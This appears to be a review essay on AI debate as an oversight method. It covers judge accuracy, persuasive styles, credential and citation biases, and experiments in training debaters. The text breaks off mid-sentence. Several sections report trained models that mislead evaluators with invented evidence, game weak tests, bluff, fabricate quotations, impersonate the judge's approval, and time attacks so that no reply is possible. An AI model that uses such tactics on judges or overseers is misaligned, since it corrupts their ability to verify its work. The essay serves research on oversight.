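Several judges can do better than one if they vote separately. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had judged the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote was right for 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The weighted vote had the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people, but it was right for only two more groups than the simple majority.

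The result is about what one would expect from combining independent verdicts. If each of three independent judges is right with probability $p$, the probability that a majority is right is

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

The 324 individual judges were right 58.6% of the time. If three such judges erred independently, their majority vote would be right 62.8% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when judges are individually right less than half the time. Groups in which most members started with the false belief were right only 41.7% of the time after the debate.

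Voting helped more in the story experiment, where individual judges were already more accurate. Combining up to six verdicts on each question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

Discussion didn't have the same benefit. In another condition, groups of two to four people discussed the debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed almost the same, at 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, each defending one of the statements, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

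### Weaker AI models as judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, but they didn't benefit from these debates as consistently. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. The changes for GPT-4o and two Gemini models were small enough that they could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It tended to side with whichever argument came first, and was right 67.7% of the time when the correct argument came first but 27.3% of the time when it came second.

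Carro and colleagues think the larger models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be talked out of a correct answer. To make AI judges start out wrong as often as people did, the researchers told half of them to hold the false general belief. Debate then tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards whatever they had been told to believe, though it corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. This is weak evidence about people, because an instruction to believe something may not affect a judge the way a real belief does. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and views. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy in debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

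AI judges on panels sometimes conformed to a wrong majority. In seven-judge panels of only Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and simulated backgrounds, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Requiring three copies of Claude to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

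### What happened to bluffs

In the story experiments, judges seldom went wrong because they believed an unsupported assertion. Khan and colleagues found that in 14% of the failed consultancies, the judge sided with the consultant despite seeing no plausible evidence. Michael and colleagues noted the influence of rhetoric or style in only two of the 24 human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Successful liars mostly quoted real passages and left out inconvenient ones. Bluffing could also hurt the side with the right answer, since judges usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. In two of those 24 debates, that side lost after its opponent exposed one of its false statements.

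These experiments did not test whether judges can resist claims of expertise, because none of them gave one debater a credential and withheld it from the other. Most debates between AI systems had the same model on both sides, so neither side had an advantage in fluency or technical vocabulary. To measure the effect of such advantages, researchers would have to deliberately vary the debaters' claims of expertise or their style.

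The story experiments also made bluffs unusually easy to expose, because an opponent could answer with a verified quote. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no verified quotes to use, and participants were not allowed to look anything up. In one debate, Debater 1 defended the statement that the United States had constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Debater 1 said the ban came in 1973 and Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Debater 2 had to defend the false statement that the government had merely funded research and then lost interest, and argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist".

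Readers who knew nothing about aviation had to rely on the two debaters' accounts of what had happened. By Debater 1's own account, the ban came three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers, so a judge who compared the dates could have sided with Debater 2 and been marked wrong. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them.

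## Can jargon, cited authority and confident delivery change the verdict?

Liu and colleagues at Brown University gave one side of a debate a persuasive style and counted how many people it won over. They used detective stories with known culprits. In half of the manipulated debates, the side given this style accused the culprit, and in the other half it accused an innocent person.

### A missing necklace and four styles of argument

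In one of the four stories, a hostess throws a party and leaves a diamond necklace on her bed, where guests on their way to the restroom can see it, and it disappears. Fiona Duncan took it, and the main clue is the marks in the bedroom carpet from pointed heels like hers. The other suspect, Colonel Barrow, wears a baggy suit with large pockets.

Two AI debaters each accused one suspect. Each side described the case, argued that its suspect was guilty and then rebutted the other side. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones. Judges read the debate but not the story.

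The researchers generated one plain debate for each story, then had a language model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles. The jargon instructions gave the example of a lawyer who calls a discrepancy in a witness's account "a localized temporal inconsistency rather than a system-wide credibility failure". The table's last two columns give the estimated effect of each style on people's verdicts, in percentage points.

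| Style | What the debater does | Shift towards that side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds a second reason, with more facts and explanation | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one fact from the opening and measures everything else against it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Restates ordinary facts in legal, forensic or technical terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
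| Fallacy | Relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The researchers recruited 400 people online. Each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict. The researchers excluded 31 people, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. That left 369, of whom 297 had read a manipulated debate and 72 a plain one.

### How far the styles moved people

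Judges sided with the side given one of the styles in 174 of the 297 debates, or 58.6%. Each side had the style about equally often, so the figure would have been about 50% if the styles had made no difference. The shift of 8.6 points has a confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2, and chance alone would produce a result this strong about twice in a thousand experiments. The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the verdicts when it had the style and 49.7% when its opponent had it, a gap of about 17 points.

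We can estimate from the published counts that judges were right about 60% of the time when the style supported the correct accusation and about 43% of the time when it supported the false one. In the plain debates they were right 51% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. Even without the added style, these debates left people close to undecided, and a persuasive style may have less effect where the evidence is clearer.

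The effect of jargon alone is uncertain. Only 75 people judged a debate in which one side used jargon, and the confidence interval runs from a moderate effect against that side to a large one in its favour. A rough calculation from the published margin of error suggests that reliably detecting a 7-point effect would take about 340 judges. Cooper's mock jurors responded to technical language only when the expert also had top credentials. None of these debaters had any credentials, so an effect near zero would fit that pattern.

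Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but the verbose debater also gave an additional relevant reason, and it is sensible for a judge to give that some weight. The extra reason doesn't fully explain the overall result, since the estimates for the other three styles average about 8 points.

Strangely, the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts in the plain debates, more than the 66.9% it won when it had a persuasive style. Taken literally, these results mean the styles helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all, but with only 72 judges, the figure for plain debates could easily be ten points too high or too low.

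### Noticing the style

After their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias, which the researchers defined as features of style or reasoning that might influence a judge. Among judges who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. The figure for the jargon debates was also 49%, and only 6 of the 75 judges identified jargon as the style in use.

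Across all four styles, 30% of judges correctly named the manipulated side. Those judges had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them, but they named the side after giving their verdicts, and people who have just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased.

Those who identified the side correctly were also only about as accurate as the others, at 52% against 51%. This makes sense because marking a side down for its style only helps when that side is wrong, and here it was right half the time. If correct and incorrect debaters use jargon equally often, it is no reason to trust or distrust either of them.

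Experience did not help either. People who said they were familiar with the style used in their debate followed it just as often as people who weren't. Those who had judged debates before were no more accurate. People who knew detective stories well did worse than those who didn't (42% against 58%), but with so many comparisons, one gap of that size could easily appear by chance.

Confident judges were no more accurate than hesitant ones. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to follow the style. In Khan's story experiment, by contrast, confident verdicts were nearly always right, perhaps because verified quotes gave the judges a sound basis for confidence.

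### Speaking order and physical evidence

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% versus 32%. Liu and colleagues read this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could reflect which stories were harder. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% in one story to 29% in another, and it was highest in the two where the culprit's accuser spoke first. There may be a real order effect, but four stories aren't enough to establish it.

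The finding about physical evidence has a similar weakness. The researchers sorted 242 written explanations by the main reason each judge gave. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for everyone else. This gap is weak support for advising judges to rely on physical evidence, because 53 of the 56 had read one of the two easier stories. In one of these, about a missing high-school quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence were right less often than the rest (63% against 76%).

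Almost all of the advantage came from the necklace story, where judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time and the others 25%. The decisive physical clue in that story was the marks in the carpet, which pointed to Fiona, so a judge who found them convincing had, in effect, already decided she was guilty. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect people from the styles, since 31 of the 45 who did so in manipulated debates chose the manipulated side.

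### What the experiment leaves out

The 8.6 points come from persuasive styles at their strongest. Before showing a manipulated debate to people, the researchers tested it on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. An average piece of jargon would probably move people less, but a debater trained to win might arrive at unusually effective jargon through similar selection.

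A more serious limit is that the opponent never responded to the style, because the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged from the plain debate. If one side called a discrepancy a "temporal inconsistency", nobody pointed out that this was just a grander name for it. Debate depends on opponents making such replies, and the experiment didn't measure how much they would help.

The debaters also argued entirely from the facts of the story, without claiming qualifications or citing outside authorities. The researchers did not vary how confident the debaters sounded. The result is evidence about the display of expertise, and only a quarter of the manipulated debates used the style closest to such a display.

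### Does a debater argue worse for an answer it rejects?

A judge might hope to hear a difference between a debater that believes its answer and one that was only told to defend it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the supersonic-aircraft debates a year later, looked for this difference in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models 300 questions about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They counted an answer as a model's belief if the model kept to it over repeated runs and a rewording, and they used the 145 questions on which all four models did so. The models then debated one another, arguing both for and against their own views, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

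All four models were more successful when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which model had written them or what that model believed, it preferred those that models had written against their own beliefs. It found these arguments clearer and more relevant. They also offered more evidence and attacked the opposing position more.

Carro and colleagues think the first result supports the premise that lying convincingly is hard. They suggest that the second may resemble a pattern in people, whose lies tend to be longer and more elaborate than their true accounts, but they doubt that the comparison applies to machines.

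A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' moral views, as a model with similar training might. If so, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief too, and its answer would win even if its arguments were worse. The judge gave the same answer to a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing for it. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't establish whether believing an answer helps a debater defend the truth.

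On either explanation, polish is a poor sign that a debater believes its argument, since the debaters wrote better arguments for positions they disagreed with. When the models could choose their position, they often defended the judge's side if the researchers had described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief. Without a description of the judge, they rarely departed from their own view. A debater's choice of position is therefore better evidence if the debater doesn't know what the judge already thinks.

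### A physician's word and a student's

Studies with AI judges have gone further in testing credentials, because researchers can run the same question thousands of times and change only a person's title. *Who Endorsed It?* tested 11 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question was followed by one sentence stating that a certain person thought the answer was, for example, B, with no reasons given. In medicine, the four possible endorsers ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

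A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly when nobody endorsed an answer. The table shows the change in percentage points when somebody endorsed one.

| Endorser | When endorsing the right answer | When endorsing a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
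| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model was right only about 19% of the time, which is worse than guessing among four options. It also became more certain of its answers. When a student endorsed the right answer, the model became less accurate. The paper's text calls this effect "near zero", but it is nearly 13 points in the published figures.

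Deferring to a physician on a medical question can be reasonable. Real physicians are right about medicine far more often than a model that scores 54%, and the model could not have known that the experimenters made the endorser wrong in half the cases. Deference becomes harmful in a debate, where the title can appear just as easily on either side.

The researchers' method does not fairly test their conclusion that an ability to reason offers no protection. They read each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, without letting it write out any reasoning first. A judge in a debate would normally be able to reason before answering.

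The researchers also looked inside the models for the source of the effect. They wrote correct answers to the same questions in an expert's style and in a beginner's, with no titles attached. For example, the expert version defined the legal term "mens rea" as the mental state required for liability, while the beginner version called it a fancy way of saying that somebody meant to do it. They recorded the model's internal activity for both versions and averaged the difference. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activity during the medical questions, a mistaken physician misled the model less. The models therefore seem to process an expert's prose and an expert's title in partly the same way. If so, a judge model that gives too much weight to credentials may also give too much weight to jargon.

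### Real and invented citations

A debater can appeal to the authority of a publication as well as a person. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) created a test called AuthorityBench, which attaches real or invented citations to true or false claims in law, medicine, science and general knowledge. They tested seven models and had another model label whether each response contained a false statement.

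Invented citations attached to true claims were the most harmful. They raised the error rate in all seven models, by 3.2 points in DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Real citations attached to true claims also raised the error rate in six of the seven models.

Khurana and colleagues describe the models as denying correct facts under pressure from authority. This is a puzzling kind of authority bias, because a model that simply deferred to citations would accept more claims and so make fewer mistakes on true ones. The models may have detected that a citation looked wrong and rejected the claim along with it. Or the labelling model may sometimes have counted accepting an invented source as an error. A single yes-or-no label can't distinguish between these explanations.

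On false claims, invented citations made Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B less likely to make an error, but made two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini more likely to. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed.

The journal's prestige made no consistent difference, and an invented article in an obscure journal had as much effect as one in *Nature*. The position of the citation mattered more. In most of the models, opening a claim with "According to" and the source did the most harm or close to it, while giving only an author's name and a year usually did the least.

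### Influences that the judge's reasons leave out

An AI judge's bias towards experts would be easier to detect if the judge's stated reasons mentioned it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether they do. They gave six AI judges pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit, and pairs of short stories. After each pair they added a label for each text, such as one saying that a human expert in the field wrote it. Then they swapped the labels and asked again. A judge that considers only the text should give the same verdict both times.

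On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 points more often when the labels credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source than when the labels were swapped. With "human" in place of "expert", the difference was 7 points. GPT-4o never mentioned the labels in its reasons. People in the detective experiment shifted by a similar amount, about 17 points, when the persuasive style switched sides, although style and labels are different kinds of influence.

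Calling one author "educated" and the other "uneducated" often had larger effects, especially on the stories, where quality is a matter of taste. The difference was 74 points for Qwen3-235B and 65 for Claude 3 Haiku, but only 8 for GPT-4o. Qwen3-235B mentioned education in 76% of its reasons on the factual questions but in 13% on the stories. Labels giving the author's sex made little difference to any judge.

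The judges wrote down their choice before their reason, so the reason explained a decision they had already made. Asking for the reasoning first might reveal more of what influenced the verdict.

Human judges rarely mention such influences either. Of 194 written explanations from the manipulated detective debates, 13 alluded to a bias and 19 to a flaw in the reasoning. One person sided with a verbose debater because the colonel's pockets "provided a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet". This reads as an ordinary judgement about evidence, and perhaps it was one. A single explanation can't show whether that person would have chosen differently after reading the plain version. Researchers can detect the effect only by swapping the style or label and comparing many verdicts.

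### Tone against accuracy

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared how an unsuitable style and a factual error affect an AI judge's scores. The researchers altered one model's answers to a standard set of questions in various ways, and GPT-4o mini judged the altered answers against another model's. Making one important fact in every answer false lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the answers sarcastic while keeping the facts lowered it by 96%, and shortening them as much as possible lowered it by 63%.

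The judge's instructions asked for a friendly, conversational tone, so it was right to penalize sarcasm to some extent. But they listed factual correctness as the first criterion. A long answer with one false statement may still be mostly useful, which could justify part of the leniency. GPT-4o mini may also have missed some of the mistakes. In a debate, an opponent would have a strong incentive to point them out.

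### Why the results differ, and what they say about people

A physician's title had a large effect on AI models, while the name of a famous journal had almost none. One likely reason is that the physicians endorsed a particular answer, and the models were often unsure of theirs. The model only had to decide whether to follow the physician, whose title stated their standing. In AuthorityBench, the model already had a claim to assess, and the citation only added a source. The models responded to the presence of a source, but apparently not to its quality.

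The models also differ in how they respond. The same invented citation makes one more credulous and another more suspicious, and a label that hardly affects GPT-4o can decide most of another judge's verdicts. Many of the models in these studies are small or old by current standards. Stronger ones may behave differently, although larger models were no less susceptible in AuthorityBench. The percentages from these experiments should not be taken as estimates of how far a credential would move a human judge.

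The detective experiment allows a rough comparison of people with AI models on the same debates. Liu and colleagues planned this comparison but left it out of their analysis, though they published the verdicts of the six AI judges that screened the debates. A count of these verdicts shows that the AI judges were right 54% of the time in the plain debates, close to the 51% for people. When the correct side used a persuasive style, accuracy rose to 78% for the AI judges and 60% for people. When the wrong side used it, accuracy fell to 28% for the AI judges and 43% for people. In one version of a story about a stolen school trophy, adding jargon in support of the false accusation reduced the number of correct AI verdicts from five out of six to none.

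This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers kept only debates that had swayed at least one of those AI judges. It still suggests that AI judges and people can be swayed in the same direction, but that the size of the effect on one doesn't reliably predict its size on the other. This matters for the plan to have a model predict human verdicts and judge most debates in place of people. If jargon sways the model more than the people it imitates, training will reward jargon more than those people would have.

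## Does training debaters to win teach them to bluff?

In most experiments so far, researchers told existing models to debate. Training the models on a judge's verdicts would also let them learn by trial and error what that particular judge finds persuasive.

### How a verdict can reward a bluff

During training, a model answers the same question several times and becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones the judge scored highly. The truth affects this process only through the judge. If a wrong answer wins because Alice mentioned a calculation she never did, training reinforces the made-up claim just as it would reinforce a sound argument. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because attempts vary by chance, a few of them contain a bluff, and training reinforces the bluffs that worked.

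Suppose, with invented figures, that Alice answers engineering questions without an opponent and gets 60% of them right. The judge accepts 80% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones, so her average reward is

$$0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=0.60$$

She then starts claiming to have run the full calculation. The judge now accepts 85% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones. Her reward rises to 0.75, although she knows no more engineering than before. To earn 0.75 without the claim, she would have to get 90% of the questions right.

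Debaters can also learn to claim expertise more easily than they can learn the engineering, because the same sentence fits every question. In their 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that skill at satisfying an AI judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did, especially when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

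An opponent can remove the incentive to bluff. If Bob points out that Alice has shown no calculation, and the judge then accepts only 20% of her wrong answers, her reward falls to 0.59, slightly less than she got by arguing plainly. But Bob receives whatever reward Alice loses, whether he talks the judge out of a right answer or a wrong one, so he now has a reason to bluff too.

### Training without an opponent

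In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They trained small language models on two tasks, then had people assess outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a long passage. For the programming task, ten students who knew the language had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

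The first column below lists the automatic stand-ins for human judgement that supplied the rewards during training. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, a model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
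| Reading, a model of people's general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, whether the program passed two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised people's approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the outputs more accurate. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the outputs produced after training and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

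The reading model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with supposed quotations giving precise figures for the economic benefits, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models got more answers right, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

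In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code behind these results. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the three settings, they found no evidence there for the original claims. They say they don't dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

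Because the bugs affected the training, the percentages still describe how often people accepted what these particular models wrote, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. The programming reward was lenient even as designed, since a program could earn full marks by passing two easy tests while failing all the harder ones.

### Training two debaters against each other

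*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared training with and without an opponent. It again used the science fiction questions, with the story hidden from the judge. One version of a small model learned by debating copies of itself, and another learned as a consultant. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, first trained on human verdicts from two earlier story experiments. Each speech earned a reward equal to the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side, whether or not that side was correct.

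Training made both the debater and the consultant more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, but became no more accurate.

The two versions learned different ways of persuading. The debater quoted nearly twice as many words as before. The consultant quoted about 70% less (an uncertain estimate), and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers then tried a different judge, GPT-4o, without special training. Debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant had apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge used in its training.

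The debaters' rebuttals seem to explain little of why the judge did better with debate than with a single consultant. The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant and 77% of the time after a debate. Averaging its verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, raised the 68% to 72%, and letting it read both consultants' speeches together raised it to 75%. The consultants never saw each other's arguments, so most of the improvement came from having evidence for both answers. Verdicts were just as accurate when debates ended before anyone could reply.

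An opponent may therefore discourage bluffing without exposing a bluff, because a bare assertion looks weak beside a speech full of genuine quotes. A debater that loses this way will learn to quote more. But the debaters in this experiment had a story to quote from, and many questions come with no such text.

### Mathematics with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used competition-style mathematics problems, which have no source text to quote. They trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone. Alice started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. They used the correct answers to measure progress and trained one comparison model directly on them.

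They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ count the right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ count the right and wrong solutions it rejects. A score of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

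Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 63 of the right ones and 27 of the 30 wrong ones is correct 66% of the time, but the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 because the judge accepts 90% of the right and the wrong solutions alike. If the judge accepted the same 63 right solutions but only 9 wrong ones, the MCC would be about 0.61.

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's reliability fell. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With Bob as critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on correct answers peaked at 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion alone and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

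The gain at the peak is small, and the comparison is based on three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and a single run on correct answers. The researchers consider the stability more important. When nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

### What Alice learned when nobody answered her

When Alice had no critic, she began to use authoritative language, take mathematical shortcuts, declare some problems flawed, and write comments as if the judge or Bob were approving her work. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

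In one published debate, the task was a math problem about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The debaters had to find the number of possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. One debater, Alice, answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain. She added a long series of assurances that the logic was clean and that her opponent, Bob, could find no flaws. The judge called her reasoning sound.

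She had assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. But the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or it may arrive at any point while the secretary is typing in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, these possibilities give $k+2$ orders instead of one, and the total is 704. A reader can see the mistake without advanced mathematics once somebody mentions letter 9, but nobody had a reason to mention it in this version of the training.

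### What Bob learned

With a critic, Alice stopped using most of these tactics, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps that she had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. He also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which seldom won him a majority of the votes. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because training rewarded him for rejections.

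The standard judge could resist some of Bob's bluffs. In one debate, Alice correctly solved a logarithm problem, and Bob declared that she had contradicted herself in handling a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and found that she hadn't.

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under fifty words. Bob relied mainly on bluffs. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. He easily swayed the judge, even though Alice's real words were in the same transcript.

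The weakened judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy both held up best when Alice could reply to Bob, less well when Bob had the last word, and worst with no critic. The rebuttal brought Alice's accuracy nearly up to the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. With the standard judge, preliminary experiments showed no benefit from adding a rebuttal.

Alice exaggerated in her rebuttals too, using capitals and accusing Bob of misconduct. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without them. When both debaters exaggerate, they may at least draw attention to the point on which they disagree.

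Another experiment suggests why Bob didn't learn to tell the truth persuasively. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect the judge was too inconsistent to give a clear signal or too hard to persuade.

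### Word limits and their cost

Even with the standard judge, these results depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In preliminary experiments without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

The researchers therefore penalized critiques and rebuttals that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but let Bob reason privately at any length. Accuracy changed similarly under all three limits. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, and the judge may then accept a wrong answer that a longer critique would have exposed. They think that with current models and rules, debaters will learn to exploit the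 judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

They are less troubled by Bob's lies than a judge might be, because they intend to use only Alice's first answer after training. On this view, Bob's job is to attack that answer as hard as possible, and he may lie as long as Alice learns to give better answers. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to train Alice, but it does little to reassure someone who must read a debate to decide what to believe. The same model also plays both parts, so discarding Bob's speeches doesn't remove what the model learned by making them.

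### A less encouraging experiment

In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic in a similar way. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotional terms, and it increasingly convinced a weaker AI judge. In a longer version of the game, the critic learned to say at first that a solution seemed correct and then attack it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

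The solver could improve while the judge got worse because a right answer only has to be accepted more often than a wrong one. If a misled judge accepts just 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the solver still does better by being right.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in this experiment could already solve most of its problems before training, and that the judge was already good at assessing the solutions. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report, so bluffing may be its main way to increase its reward. The order of speeches may matter too. The critic still spoke last in Wells and colleagues' longer game, despite the extra speeches, while the solver spoke last in the DeepMind experiment because it was given a rebuttal. The experiments differ in too many other respects to show which of these explanations is right.

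Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none. Gould and colleagues (2026), who selected the best of many drafts as a substitute for training, found that a critic's speeches improved accuracy but that optimizing the critic improved it little further.

### When the judge is a person

None of these debate experiments trained models directly on verdicts from people. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to provide more of the rewards in future, partly because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words or word fragments, far more than a person could assess quickly. People would design the rules and audit the results. A human judge may therefore face debaters that were trained on an AI judge's verdicts.

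Some of those habits would probably fail with people, who are unlikely to mistake Alice's imitation of a judge for a real endorsement. Invented statistics and an authoritative tone are more likely to work, and some tactics learned from automatic rewards do also fool people. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, but some of its faulty programs also passed every test the human evaluators wrote.

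The judge in the DeepMind experiment also stayed fixed, so the same trick could work on it thousands of times. A person who judges many debates can become suspicious of a familiar tactic, but the experiment on estimating strangers' weights suggests that this happens only after the person finds out it was a trick.

The standard judge could solve two-thirds of the problems without help, so it was hardly a novice. The weakened judge, which couldn't work through a solution before giving its verdict, may be a better guide to how a layperson would fare with competition mathematics, and Bob learned to bluff most against that judge. But a layperson could have caught some of his bluffs without knowing any mathematics, by checking whether Alice had written the words he attributed to her.

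## What helps a judge check a claim instead of trusting the speaker?

A judge who compares Bob's quotations with Alice's text doesn't have to trust either. Few claims are that easy to check, and judges don't always make the checks they could. An experiment from May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggests that a critic may be of little use to a judge who doesn't make those checks.

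### Criticism as a claim to check

In this experiment, one AI model, the proposer, answered a problem and defended its answer. A copy of the model, the critic, read the answer and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The judge saw the whole problem and answer, so it lacked skill rather than information. In consultancy, the proposer defended its chosen answer without a critic.

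Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, explain that they chose tasks whose answers a computer can check. They used 976 problems from programming competitions and 120 logic puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for accepting everything. For each possible verdict,

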